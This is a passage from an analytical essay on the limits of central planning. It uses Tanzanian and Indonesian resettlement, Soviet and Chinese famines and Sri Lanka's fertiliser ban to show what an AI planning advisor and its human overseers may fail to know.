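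He also objected that the board would have to decide which managers received capital but couldn't trust their claims about how well they would use it, because they would be risking the state's property rather than their own. To control investment, the board would have to "check and repeat all the calculations of the entrepreneur". Managers would care less about being right than about being able to prove afterwards that their decision had been reasonable.

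Lange was right that calculation would become easy. In 1967 he still conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and AI advisors make that concession look less important. He also had a good point against Hayek about long-term investment. Prices reflect current conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions. Nobody wanted a television set until there was a television industry, so nobody could have worked out from market prices how many to make. The same is true of 800 new villages. But Lange's computer couldn't have worked it out either, because nobody can enter data on wants that don't exist yet.

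### Four kinds of missing knowledge

An overseer who concludes only that the advisor "lacks local knowledge" doesn't know what to do about it, because more data would correct only some of the advisor's ignorance. It helps to separate four kinds of ignorance.

| What the planner lacks | Definition | In the resettlement plan | What would bring it to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered records | Facts that people have recorded, but in places that the planner has not brought together | Soil maps | Better data |
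| Unsayable skill | Judgement that someone uses but cannot put into words well enough for a stranger to act on | The feel for when to plant | Apprenticeship or observation |
| Withheld facts | Facts that someone could state but keeps back because telling is against their interest | Hidden grain stores and side income | Changed incentives |
| Facts that do not exist yet | Facts that nobody can know beforehand, because they arise only when people act | How neighbours will share a new well | A trial |

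An AI advisor is likely to do best with knowledge that is recorded but scattered. One office may have an old soil survey, another may have drilling logs, and a seed merchant may have twenty years of sales figures. The advisor can read all of them in an afternoon if somebody tells it they exist. A salty well that villagers know about but nobody has recorded is a borderline case. The villagers would readily mention it and a clerk could quickly write it down, so the remedy is still to collect data. Overseers should ask how old the plan's records are and who might hold others that the advisor hasn't seen.

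Knowing when to plant is a borderline case of skill that can't be put into words. According to legend, Native Americans told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Scott points out that this rule adjusts to each hillside and each spring, whereas an almanac must give one date for a whole region, which tends to be late for safety. Anyone can repeat the rule, but Scott suspects that it was only part of what an experienced planter went by. Such a planter would also have noticed when the blackbirds returned and the mayflies hatched, and might have waited if the signs disagreed.

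An observer can sometimes put into words what the skilled person can't. Scott retells a story from medical training about a doctor who was unusually good at spotting early syphilis but couldn't explain how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks and realised that he was responding to a slight tremor in their eyes. After that, any doctor could look for it. The story may be embellished, but it suggests a method. The ministry could send people to work beside good farmers for a few seasons, though this would be slow. It is unclear whether an AI system could learn such skills from data instead. Meanwhile, the overseer can ask where the plan depends on someone's judgement on the spot, and whether people with that judgement will be there and free to use it.

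More data and observation won't help much when people have a reason to mislead officials. A family with six goats may report two if officials tax goats, but ten if they compensate families for goats lost in the move. So for each figure in the plan, the overseer should ask what people stood to gain or lose by their answers when officials collected it.

One remedy is to let families refuse to move. The family with goats and beans would lose by moving, so it would probably stay. The ministry would learn that its offer was too low without learning about the goats, much as Hayek's manufacturers respond to a shortage of tin without knowing its cause.

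People sometimes keep useful knowledge to themselves without meaning to hide it. When Scott lived in a Malaysian village, red ants were destroying the fruit on a prized mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, knew that small black ants were their enemies. He set out dried palm fronds for the black ants to lay their eggs in, then moved the fronds to the tree. The black ants drove off the red ones and saved the crop. Mat Isa was reluctant to explain any of this, but only because he found it dull compared with the usual gossip. This is a borderline case of withheld facts. To learn about the ants, the ministry would need officials curious enough to ask, but it wouldn't need to change anyone's incentives.

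Five hundred families can't say how they will share a new well until they have worked out who goes first, whether anyone may wash clothes there and who pays when the pump breaks. Hayek came to think that much economic knowledge is of this kind. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he argued that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown, and that there would be no point in holding a contest if we already knew who would win.

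If all 500 families came from one valley, they might bring their old water rules, and an advisor that knew those rules could make a fair guess at how they would share water. This is a borderline case because part of the answer already exists. Nobody knows next year's rainfall yet, but it doesn't depend on how the families behave, so past rainfall is a reasonable guide. The overseer should ask what the plan needs people to do in circumstances none of them has faced, and whether the ministry could put a few of them in those circumstances first.

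### When custom is wrong

Local people can still be wrong. The rusty sickles that Seabright described killed newborns, and villagers who raked up leaf litter for generations damaged the forests they relied on.

By the sixteenth century, people in India, China, the Middle East and Europe were protecting themselves from smallpox by *variolation*, in which they scratched material from a mild case into a healthy person's skin or had the person inhale it. Scott admires this as a discovery made by trial and error, without modern science. By his figures, variolation killed 1 to 3 percent of those who received it, while an epidemic killed one or two in every six. In the 1790s the English doctor Edward Jenner introduced vaccination with cowpox, which killed about one in a thousand. Variolation was therefore 10 to 30 times as deadly as vaccination, and variolated patients could also infect others.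 It was far better than doing nothing, but keeping to it out of respect for local knowledge once vaccination was available would have led to many avoidable deaths.

People learn well from experience when results come quickly, are easy to see and happen often. A farmer who plants too early loses seedlings to frost within weeks and can try again the next year. Other harms are harder to learn from, because infection is invisible, worn-out soil takes decades to show, and a variolated patient may pass smallpox to a stranger in the next village. The ministry therefore has good reason to trust farmers about planting dates, but much less reason to trust them about whether clear water is free of germs, which a laboratory can test.

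The ministry also has to consider whose knowledge it is hearing. Scott acknowledges that guilds, religious groups and men in general have often kept useful skills to themselves. An elder who speaks for a village may defend a custom mainly because he benefits from it.

People often give up a custom readily when they see something better. Explorers in nineteenth-century West Africa met groups who lived mainly on maize, an American crop they had probably grown for no more than two generations. Scott has no doubt that Mat Isa would have bought a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one. So when outside science is right, the ministry can often just offer it. The argument for letting each family choose is weaker when one family's choice can harm others, as with contagious disease.

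A contributor to *The Aestheticising Vice by Paul Seabright*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, argues that outside science and local knowledge work better together than apart. Jenner's discovery supports this. He got the idea from a girl who told him she was safe from smallpox because she had already had cowpox, and he then tested it.

Sometimes local knowledge is out of date. Ramkumar (2026), in *James C. Scott on mêtis*, considers people facing dangers that their community has never met, such as rapidly rising seas around some Pacific islands or the spread of desert into farmland in Madagascar. They have no experience to draw on and may not have time to gain it. An advisor with a good climate model could know more about the next twenty years there than the oldest farmer does, and it might be right to recommend that people leave. But Ramkumar also notes that experts have long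 given that advice without understanding how people live, and that practical knowledge (mêtis) doesn't transfer easily because people develop it in one particular place. If the ministry moved 400,000 households, many skilled farmers would become beginners. Economists have measured this kind of loss in Indonesia.

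## Resettlement schemes in Tanzania and Indonesia

Indonesia's government moved two million people between 1979 and 1988 and placed them almost at random, which has let economists measure how much farmers lose when their new land is unlike their old land. Tanzania's resettlement in the 1970s, known as *villagization*, is harder to interpret, because force, haste, drought and world prices may all have affected the harvest at about the same time. But it resembles the farm ministry's plan much more closely, because Tanzania's government also wanted to gather scattered farmers into villages where it could give them schools, clinics and clean water, and where they would grow more food.

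### Tanzania's voluntary villages

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, said in December 1962 that farmers would have to live in "proper villages" before they could use tractors. *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (Coulson 1975) counts about 1,000 settlement schemes that formed spontaneously in 1962 and 1963. The youth league of TANU, the ruling party, led about half of them, and about a third tried to grow sisal, a fibre crop. One group of villages, the Ruvuma Development Association, inspired many of the ideas that Nyerere published in 1967. Ruvuma seemed to prove that farmers would live and work together voluntarily.

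Other schemes did less well. Coulson reports that their problems convinced officials that change had to be planned, partly because the civil service couldn't supervise so many projects. Nyerere therefore took his model from one success among about a thousand attempts, which is weak evidence about how later ones would do.

The government then tried villages of its own. On the World Bank's advice, it settled selected farmers on schemes where officials supervised "modern" farming. By the end of 1965 there were 23 such schemes, with about 3,400 families. Mapolu writes in *Tanzania* that they cost an enormous amount and produced very little. Officials controlled the land, tools and seed, sold the harvest, and paid the settlers whatever remained after costs. The settlers came to see themselves as government employees, and some stopped working in protest at their pay. The government withdrew the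 policy in 1966.

In 1967 Nyerere returned to the voluntary idea under the name *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood" in Swahili. People would choose to live together and farm in common, and the state could provide them with services more easily. Nyerere often spent weeks in the villages, working and giving advice. Even so, by 1970 only about 531,000 people, less than 5 percent of the mainland population, lived in *ujamaa* villages. This suggested that most families thought it was a poor offer, but the government decided to make them move.

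### How many people moved

Lal (2014), in *Self Reliance and the State*, says resettlement became compulsory in 1973. African Arguments' *Tanzania*, a report that includes interviews with people who lived through the scheme, dates the change to 1972. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2022), in *State Building in a Diverse Society*, date it to the end of 1969, when the government set a 1976 target for moving the whole rural population. Mapolu's village counts suggest that, whatever the rules were, officials didn't use force nationwide until about 1974.

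| Date | Villages | People living in them | Average per village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,956 | 531,000 | 271 |
| 1974 | 5,628 | 2,028,000 | 360 |
| After the first full year of compulsion | 6,384 | 9,150,000 | 1,433 |
| 1977 | 7,300 | More than 13 million | 1,849 |

After 1974 the number of villages grew by only about 30 percent, while the total number of people living in them grew more than sixfold. Officials were mostly making villages bigger, which tends to put houses further from fields. The farm ministry's villages would be bigger still, with about 2,500 people each if the average household has five members.

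Estimates of how many people moved range from five million to nine million or more. James Scott, quoted in African Arguments, estimates at least five million. The Citizen's *Nyerere's 'ujamaa' villages as economic development clusters* gives eight million, and Mapolu gives as many as nine million between 1973 and 1975. Others estimate that 80 to 90 percent of the rural population moved.

The higher figures probably include people who stayed where they were. Mapolu's nine million is close to the villages' total population after the first year of compulsion, and two million of those people had lived there before it began. Some farmers already lived in large settlements, which officials only had to register. In the Rufiji delta, officials created villages by drawing boundaries around people without moving them (Briggs 1979, *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania*). The villages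 gained about 11 million residents between 1974 and 1977. If Scott's minimum is right, up to six million of them may have joined a village only on paper. An overseer who counted registered villagers would have greatly overestimated how much the countryside had changed.

### How officials chose the sites

The central government gave little guidance on how to carry out the moves and left them to district officials, some of whom enforced the policy much more zealously than others. Mapolu writes that officials above all rushed the moves, and that they also chose some unsuitable sites, put too many people in some villages and sometimes used violence.

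The opposition politician Tundu Lissu, who was six at the time, told African Arguments what happened to his village, Mahambe. In 1974 officials planned to move it to barren land in the middle of a forest. Village elders travelled to Dar es Salaam to protest, and the government dropped the plan. Later that year officials said Mahambe would have to go because it had fewer than the required 250 households. The villagers used their contacts to have smaller settlements nearby demolished first, so that their residents would bring Mahambe up to the minimum. Officials then found the houses were too scattered and demolished them. The villagers rebuilt the whole village in straight lines within weeks, without government help.

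This is Lissu's childhood memory, and he is a critic of the ruling party, so some details may be wrong. But the villagers were working to meet two requirements that the government could easily check, the number of households and the straightness of the rows, and neither measured whether Mahambe had good land. Lissu says the people making the decisions had never been there.

### What ruined the harvests

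Tanzania exported 540,000 tons of surplus maize in 1970 but imported 300,000 tons in 1974. By 1975, food production per person had fallen to its 1960 level. African Arguments takes these figures from the Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani, who attributes the decline to compulsion.

The dates don't fit that explanation very well. In 1974 only about 14 percent of mainland Tanzanians lived in the new villages, so most of the moves came too late to explain most of the change in the maize trade. Earlier local operations and moves during the 1974 growing season could have done some damage, but something else was probably also reducing the supply of maize.

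Sources disagree about whether drought caused the food shortages. The Citizen's *Tanzania in the 1970s* describes a severe drought in 1973 and 1974, and quotes a New York Times report that blamed the crisis on two years of drought and on upheaval in the world economy. Mapolu cites Coulson, who argues that rainfall records don't support drought as the cause. The district data that Carlitz and colleagues use give Coulson's view some support. On their scale, where zero means no drought, the average district scored −0.02 in 1974 and −0.11 in 1976, and even the worst district in 1974 was only about 0.6 standard deviations below normal. However, these data don't cover 1973, and a yearly score can miss rain that falls at the wrong time.

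Prices may have mattered too. Mapolu points out that farmers sell more when crops pay well and go back to feeding themselves when they don't. State agencies and cooperatives had replaced private traders as buyers of crops. If they paid too little, farmers could grow as much maize as before but sell them less of it, and the government would have to import maize for the towns. Mapolu also reports that food crop production grew by 5 percent a year between 1972 and 1980. This is hard to reconcile with a lasting collapse, although Mapolu regards the programme as a failure.

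The villages could still have reduced output, for example by lengthening the walk to the fields. Carlitz and colleagues report that people usually moved less than eight kilometres. A family that kept farming its old field eight kilometres away would have walked for more than three hours a day, at five kilometres an hour. Officials who overlooked this missed something any farmer could have told them. But the climate eight kilometres away is much the same, so most families could probably still use what they knew about the weather.

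Coercion causes problems even when the land is good. The settlers of the early 1960s had joined voluntarily, but they lost interest once officials controlled the harvest. Farmers moved by force had even less reason to work hard on a village field. Forced moves also made the planners' mistakes harder to see, because families could no longer signal that a site was bad by refusing to move there.

The evidence doesn't show how much of the damage each cause did. Drought and prices probably explain more of the 1974 crisis than critics of villagization usually acknowledge, and the rushed moves probably made the following years worse. A better test would compare harvests in heavily and lightly resettled districts that had similar rain. Carlitz and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they studied the scheme's effect on people's attitudes.

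### What children learned in the new villages

Nyerere also wanted to unite a country of more than 120 ethnic groups. While the government was moving people, it introduced political education from the fourth year of primary school, which taught pupils to put the nation before the tribe. Carlitz and colleagues asked whether growing up with both the villages and the lessons had a lasting effect.

Heavily resettled districts may already have been different, so comparing them directly with other districts would have been misleading. The researchers instead measured the gap between two generations within each district. People born from 1960 to 1971 were young enough for the lessons, while those born from 1948 to 1959 were too old. Suppose the younger group feels 2 points more Tanzanian than the older one in a lightly resettled district, and 7 points more in a heavily resettled one. This method,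 called *difference-in-differences*, attributes the extra 5 points to the policy. It assumes that the gap would have been the same in both districts without the policy. The researchers support this assumption by showing that attitudes among people too old for the lessons had been moving in parallel in the two kinds of district.

Researchers measured resettlement in Tanzania by the share of each district's rural people who lived in registered villages in 1978. The main sample was 849 people in 52 districts, whom interviewers had asked in 2005 and 2008 whether they felt more Tanzanian or more a member of their ethnic group. An increase of one standard deviation in resettlement (about 8 percentage points) strengthened national identity in the younger generation by 0.23 standard deviations. There was no clear effect among people who hadn't finished primary school, which suggests that school lessons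 mattered more than the move itself.

The younger generation in these districts also saw the state as more legitimate. They were more likely to say that citizens should respect authority rather than question their leaders, and that the government should look after people like a parent. Carlitz and colleagues interpret this as a lower demand for democratic accountability. Support for one-party rule appeared higher, but this could be due to chance. People didn't trust other ethnic groups more than before, and on several measures they were poorer than the comparison group.

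These results have some limitations. On average, 95 percent of a district's rural people lived in registered villages, so the results depend heavily on the few districts where the share was much lower. The researchers knew where people lived when interviewed but not where they had grown up, so selective migration could explain part of the effect on identity, though they calculate that it explains at most 36 percent. Of those interviewed, 59 percent thought the government had sent the interviewer, which may have made them more polite about authority. The researchers adjusted for this in their results on identity.

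An earlier thesis by one of the researchers, Philip Osafo-Kwaako, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It studied people who had experienced the villages or the lessons but not both, and found that they had stronger ethnic identity and supported one-party rule less. The two results are compatible if it took both the villages and the lessons to produce loyalty. But an overseer who had seen only one of the results could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the whole policy.

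### What counts as failure

Villagization clearly failed to establish communal farming. According to *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania*, systematic efforts to introduce it had ended by 1975, when officials were still moving people. Food production did badly, though the reasons are disputed. The record on services is mixed. Lesira Samburi, a Maasai leader whose homestead was burned by officials, told African Arguments that most of his community came to see that living together brought better services. School enrolment was close to 90 percent by 1978, but it was rising across the country, and Carlitz and colleagues find that villagization itself raised the share of children who finished primary school only modestly.

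National unity was one of Nyerere's aims from the start, so his defenders can fairly count it as a success. Adding an aim after the results are known would be less fair. If harvests fell, officials at the farm ministry could point to the new schools, and if the schools stood empty, they could point to the roads. The ministry should therefore write down its aims, and what would count as failure for each, before the first family moves. It should also decide how much food it would give up to achieve its other aims.

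Legitimacy is a particularly awkward aim because a government can increase it by teaching children not to question the government. The same lessons make people less likely to complain when a village has no water. Scott lists a weak civil society as one of four conditions for disaster, and Tanzania's scheme seems to have weakened civil society further. Mapolu argues that the whole purpose of villagization was to control the peasants. If so, the government achieved one of its main aims, but few villagers would have called that a success.

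Ethiopia's military government nevertheless modelled its own programme on Soviet and Tanzanian schemes. *Villagisation in Ethiopia's Arsi Region* traces the programme from parts of the Bale region in 1978 to a nationwide campaign that began in late 1985. The first villages served a military purpose. According to the reference work Country Studies, the government forced ethnic Somali and Oromo people in Bale into clustered villages after a war with Somalia, while officially promising better services. The national plan was to move 33 million people by 1994, typically into villages of 500 families, the same size as in the farm ministry's plan. Officials rarely surveyed the land first, local associations competed to build villages fastest, and most of the promised clinics and schools never appeared. The government abandoned the policy in 1990. Its leaders had known about Tanzania's failures,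 so the farm ministry can't assume that its advisor's plan avoids these mistakes just because the advisor has read about them.

### Indonesia's near-random placement

Indonesia is a cleaner test of how much harm planners' ignorance does, because almost all of its settlers volunteered. The government thought Java and Bali were overcrowded and wanted more rice, so its Transmigration Program offered poor families, most of them landless labourers, free transport to other islands, a house, supplies for the first few seasons, and two hectares of land allotted by lottery. The programme cost about $3,330 per person in 2000 prices.

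Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues, in *Skill Transferability, Migration, and Development* (2016), studied 814 of the new villages. They needed settlers whose destinations were unrelated to their skills, and found them here because officials had assigned people in a hurry. Oil money had expanded the programme so quickly that officials placed people on whatever land the provinces offered. One agency held the information about settlers, while another built the settlements. Many planners also believed that Javanese and Balinese farmers would do better than the locals anywhere, so they saw no need to match people to land. Families waited a few days in one of four transit camps and went wherever a settlement was opening. They couldn't choose, and in one survey 82 percent knew nothing about the soil or climate at their destination.

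The typical village received people from 46 of the 119 districts of Java and Bali. To check that placement was close to random, the researchers tested whether better-matched villages started with other advantages, such as naturally better rice land or better-educated neighbours. Only one of 24 tests showed a clear difference, and that difference would have made the effect they found look smaller.

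They then measured how closely each village resembled the places its settlers came from. They compared features such as altitude, slope, rainfall, temperature, and the soil's texture, drainage and acidity. Because these have different units, they converted each one to standard deviations. For a village j, the similarity score is

A_j = −Σ_i π_ij Σ_g |x_ig − x_jg|

where x_ig is feature g in home district i, x_jg is the same feature in the village, and π_ij is the share of the village's settlers born in district i. Suppose 60 percent of the settlers come from a district whose differences from the village add up to 1, and 40 percent from a district where they add up to 3. The village scores −(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = −1.8. If everyone had come from the first district, it would score −1, which is a better match.

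An increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised rice yields by 20 percent, or about half a ton per hectare on an average of 2.5 tons. This was about twice the yield gap between farmers with no schooling and those who had finished junior secondary school. The harvests were from 2001 and 2002, so farmers had not fully adapted even after 13 years or more. Differences in soil mattered most. The losses were steepest in the worst-matched third of villages and levelled off in the rest, so avoiding very poor matches was more important than finding perfect ones.

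Similarity had almost no effect on the yields of cash crops such as rubber and oil palm, which farmers tend in much the same way everywhere. This is good evidence that skill explains the result, because better roads or healthier settlers would have helped those crops too. Settlers whose language was closer to the local one also grew more rice, perhaps because they could learn from their neighbours. Some farmers in badly matched villages limited the damage by switching to cash crops, but a one standard deviation better match still meant 6 to 12 percent more income in 2010, judging by how brightly villages were lit at night.

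When oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, the government cut the programme and left many planned sites without settlers. Bazzi and colleagues compared these sites with the ones that had received people. The settled villages were about twice as densely populated and produced roughly 60 percent more farm output by value, but they did so by farming more land. Their output per hectare was no higher, and neither was their night-time light, a rough measure of economic activity. Poor matches between settlers' farming skills and the land may be part of the reason. The settlers may still have gained, since 71 percent said in a 1984 survey that they earned more than before they moved.

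### Two readings of the Indonesian study

This study offers a lot of support for Scott's doubts about planners. The settlers were willing, they had land and supplies, and most had grown rice all their lives. Many still did badly for years because much of what they knew applied only to the soil they had left. The planners had assumed that good farmers would farm well anywhere. The farm ministry's advisor makes a similar assumption when it compares a family's present harvest with the yield of a research station, as if the family would farm equally well in either place.

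But a planner can also take encouragement from it. Bazzi and colleagues simulated a simple procedure that filled the villages one at a time with the best-matched settlers still available, and they estimate that it would have raised total rice production by 27 percent. The procedure needed only the settlers' home districts, where they had learned to farm, and maps of soil, land and climate, all of which an office can record. Planners could therefore have kept the farmers' skill useful, even if it was tacit, without interviewing them or understanding how they judged their soil.

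The 27 percent is an estimate from a simulation, and it applies the average effect of similarity to everyone even though the benefit levels off. Planners in 1979 also lacked most of the necessary data, which an AI advisor today could obtain easily. Matching settlers by soil would also have conflicted with another aim of the programme, because it would have put more neighbours from the same district together, while the government deliberately mixed people from different provinces to build a nation. When the researchers averaged yields over all crops by their market value, similarity made little difference, because cash crops earned so much more than rice.

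Migrants who moved to the same islands without the programme generally settled in places that resembled home, and they did so without a planner or a soil database. Most of the programme's settlers, however, were too poor to move on their own. The farm ministry could combine the two approaches. Its advisor could work out how closely the land around each new village resembles the land each family farms now, and the ministry could give families that comparison and let them choose a village or stay where they are.

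## Large agricultural schemes that failed, and one that succeeded

The Indonesian scheme failed mostly because its planners didn't know enough. Some other large farming schemes did far more harm because a ruler put getting grain ahead of feeding farmers, or because officials knowingly reported poor harvests as good ones.

### Two farms planned from a distance

In December 1928 the American agricultural economist M. L. Wilson and two colleagues spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a wheat farm for the Soviet government. By James Scott's account, the farm was to cover about 500,000 acres, and they settled its layout, machinery, workforce and work schedule without having seen the land. An American adviser, almost certainly Wilson, spent the following summer visiting possible sites near Rostov in southern Russia, according to the University of Illinois Library's description of his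 papers.

The farm the Soviet state actually built had about 375,000 acres for wheat. It grew a lot of grain in its early years but failed economically. Scott blames things the plan had treated as details, such as the soil, weather, roads and workers' habits.

Britain made a similar mistake after the Second World War. The country was short of cooking fat, and in 1946 the head of a trading company suggested growing groundnuts (peanuts) by machine in East Africa. A small government mission toured the region for nine weeks. Its plan, published in February 1947, was to clear 3.2 million acres, mostly in Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania), and divide them into 107 farms, at a cost of about £24 million. Ministers thought the shortage was too urgent to wait for a pilot.

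Almost no one lived at Kongwa, the first site, because water was so scarce. The planners saw the small population as an advantage, since they would have few people to move. Rain was unreliable, and in the dry season the clay baked so hard that it damaged the machines. Many of the tractors were second-hand and broke down faster than the workshops could repair them. The plan was to plant 150,000 acres in the first year, but the managers planted about 7,500.

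The failure was therefore visible by the end of 1947, but the government continued until January 1951, when it wrote off about £36 million. Newspapers and the opposition in Parliament attacked the scheme for years, and in 1949 its auditors complained about the state of its accounts, but ministers who had defended it in public were slow to give it up. Still, they sincerely wanted groundnuts, and nobody starved. Most of the damage came from ignorance of the soil and the rain, which a trial on a few hundred acres over two or three seasons would probably have corrected.

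### Grain and famine in Ukraine

Soviet collectivization was a much larger scheme, and ignorance explains much less of what it did. The government wanted to industrialise quickly and have agriculture pay for it. It took grain from the countryside to feed the towns, to export and to store. It also merged family farms into large collective ones, which officials expected to be more productive.

*Soviet Russia*, by Chamberlin, an American journalist who was there, reports that less than 5 percent of peasants had voluntarily joined collective farms after years of economic pressure and persuasion. The government began using force in late 1929. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 percent of rural households belonged to collective farms, and in Ukraine almost 70 percent did.

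The famine that followed killed about seven million people across the Soviet Union, according to the most cited estimate, though others range from 5 to 10.8 million. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million of the dead were in Ukraine. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reconstructs the harvest from formerly secret records, because the published figures were exaggerated. It finds that Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. The state took less grain in 1932 than in 1930, but its share of the harvest rose from 33 to 46 percent.

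That left rural Ukrainians with roughly half a kilogram of grain each per day, about 30 percent less than they needed. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in Ukraine would have had 0.79 kilograms, slightly more than the 0.778 the researchers count as enough. The rest of the Soviet Union had grown enough to feed itself without Ukrainian grain.

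Historians disagree about why Ukraine suffered so badly. Some describe a deliberate attack on Ukrainians. Others, including Davies and Wheatcroft in a leading economic history of the famine, argue that Ukraine suffered because it was a farming region with bad weather, and that the policy had no ethnic bias. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine.

Markevich and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. More people died in provinces where more of the population was Ukrainian, even when the provinces had grown the same amount of grain per person. The size of the harvest made no clear difference among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians. The state also took more grain from provinces with more Ukrainians, even when their harvests were similar. The researchers calculate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92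 percent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people. Nineteen provinces is a small sample, but the pattern also appears between districts within provinces, and among provinces outside Ukraine.

*The Political Economy of Famine* (Naumenko 2021) had earlier estimated that weather explains at most 8.1 percent of the excess deaths in Ukraine and collectivization up to 52 percent. *Stalin's Famine*, a summary of this research, suggests that collective farms made it easier to take grain, which would make the two findings consistent.

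News of starvation reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, but the government did not reduce its demands. Peasants ate their seed grain, which made the next harvest worse. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had objected to their quotas. He lowered the targets somewhat, but he treated the bad news as proof of disloyalty and sent two of his closest deputies to Ukraine and the North Caucasus to collect the grain still owed. In December the leadership blamed nationalists for sabotaging the collection, and in January 1933 it closed the borders of both regions so that hungry peasants could not leave.

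### What better information would have changed

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Project Syndicate in June 2023, used this famine to answer people who hope that AI will make central planning work. He argued that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could, so the problem was not a failure to compute the right allocation of food. An AI system that could do all the calculations of a market would still leave open who controlled it and what they wanted.

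Acemoglu puts the deaths in Ukraine at five million. Markevich and colleagues accept a lower figure, but their evidence supports the main point. If a family has hidden 50 kilograms of grain under the floor, a planner who wants everyone to eat can use this fact to send aid to the neighbours first. A planner who wants grain will send someone to dig it up, so the family is safer if that planner knows less.

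Even a ruthless government might act differently with better information. Soviet planners intended to leave peasants enough food to work, and the famine deaths left fewer people to farm. The rural population took much longer to recover than production did, and the state seems to have sent extra tractors to replace the lost labour. A ruler who wanted only grain and thought ten years ahead might have taken less if he had foreseen this. But the bias against Ukrainians suggests that Stalin's government wanted something besides grain.

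The farm ministry's current officials want people fed, but their successors may not, and those successors would inherit any register of crops, stores and livestock that the ministry compiled to help its advisor. Before approving a plan, an overseer should therefore also consider what a hostile minister could do with the records and powers it creates.

### How fixed quotas starved productive districts

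China's Great Leap Forward began in 1958. Mao Zedong's government gathered farmers into huge communes, moved many of them into industry and promoted untested methods, such as sowing seed far more densely than usual. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people.

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that the countryside as a whole had enough food to prevent famine. Grain production per person fell by 15 percent in 1959, but even after the state took its share, villages kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the estimated 804 needed to survive. So some places must have had far less than others. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person.

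Their explanation is that the government set each region's quota in advance, based on earlier harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose each person needs 100 kilograms of grain a year to survive. The state expects district A to grow 400 kilograms per person and district B to grow 250, so it sets quotas of 200 and 50 kilograms per person, which should leave each district with 200. Then both harvests fall by 30 percent.

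| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest per person | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota fixed in advance | 200 kg | 50 kg |
| Actual harvest | 280 kg | 175 kg |
| Left after the fixed quota | 80 kg | 125 kg |
| Left if the state takes the planned percentage instead | 140 kg | 140 kg |

District A starves even though it grows more food and the average left in the two districts is above 100 kilograms. If the state had taken the same percentages of the actual harvest, 50 percent from A and 20 percent from B, both districts would have survived and the state would have collected less. Meng and colleagues estimate that fixed quotas of this kind explain 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. The farm ministry's plan could have the same flaw if families had to repay their seed and fertiliser with a fixed number of sacks.

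The government couldn't easily adjust the quotas because it didn't know how much each place had grown. Communications were poor, and officials also overstated their harvests. If officials at each of four levels add 10 percent to the figure they receive, the capital gets a number that is 46 percent too high. The leadership later blamed local officials for this, but it had made it dangerous to report honestly. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views. That autumn the state took an even larger share of the harvest than it had the year before.

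Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government didn't respond systematically until that summer. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the villages, which used up 30 million tons of reserves. The Great Leap combined all three faults. Its planners misunderstood farming, put industry and exports ahead of the peasants, and had taught their officials not to report problems.

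An AI advisor that trusted the reported harvests would have recommended the same quotas. It would have done better to look for evidence that nobody had a reason to falsify. Meng and colleagues did this decades later. They estimated harvests from weather and soil, and used the 1990 census to find the counties where unusually few people born around the famine had survived.

### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

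On 22 April 2021 Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, announced a ban on importing chemical fertilisers and pesticides. It became law two weeks later. In September 2020, the agriculture minister had planned only to increase the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30 percent over three years.

The government said it was protecting people's health, especially from a kidney disease of unknown cause that is common in the north central region. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found nothing that justified a nationwide ban. The government also had a financial reason. It was running out of foreign currency, and fertiliser imports and subsidies cost about $400 million a year.

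Simple arithmetic would have shown that the plan couldn't work. Imported urea, a chemical fertiliser, had been supplying rice with about 65,500 tons of nitrogen a year. Cost figures from Drechsel and colleagues imply that even if farmers had used every organic source available in 2021, they would have been about 54,000 tons short. Several years of investment in composting and waste collection would have reduced the gap to about 32,000 tons. Filling the gap with the imported seaweed fertiliser that the government tried to buy would have cost almost three times as much as using urea. The researchers had little trouble finding data for these estimates, much of which came from the government.

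Farmers also gave a warning when Abeysinghe, Amarasekara and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,042 of them by telephone in July for *Organic Fertiliser Transition in Sri Lanka*. Almost two-thirds agreed that the country should move to fully organic farming, so they were not simply hostile to the policy. But 85 percent expected smaller harvests without chemicals, and half expected to lose more than 40 percent. Only one in five said they had the knowledge they needed, knew which organic fertilisers suited their crops and knew how to apply them.

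Economists had calculated that rice productivity could fall by 33 percent, according to a US government report quoted by S&P Global (2022). In the main growing season of 2021/22, the average yield fell by 33.76 percent from the year before, according to official data reported in Daily Mirror's *National average rice yield hits nearly 50-year-low in Maha season*. A match this close must be partly luck, but the forecast was clearly good enough to act on. The country had to import more than 800,000 tons of rice. Share Magazine puts the cost at $400 million, about as much as the country had been spending on fertiliser each year.

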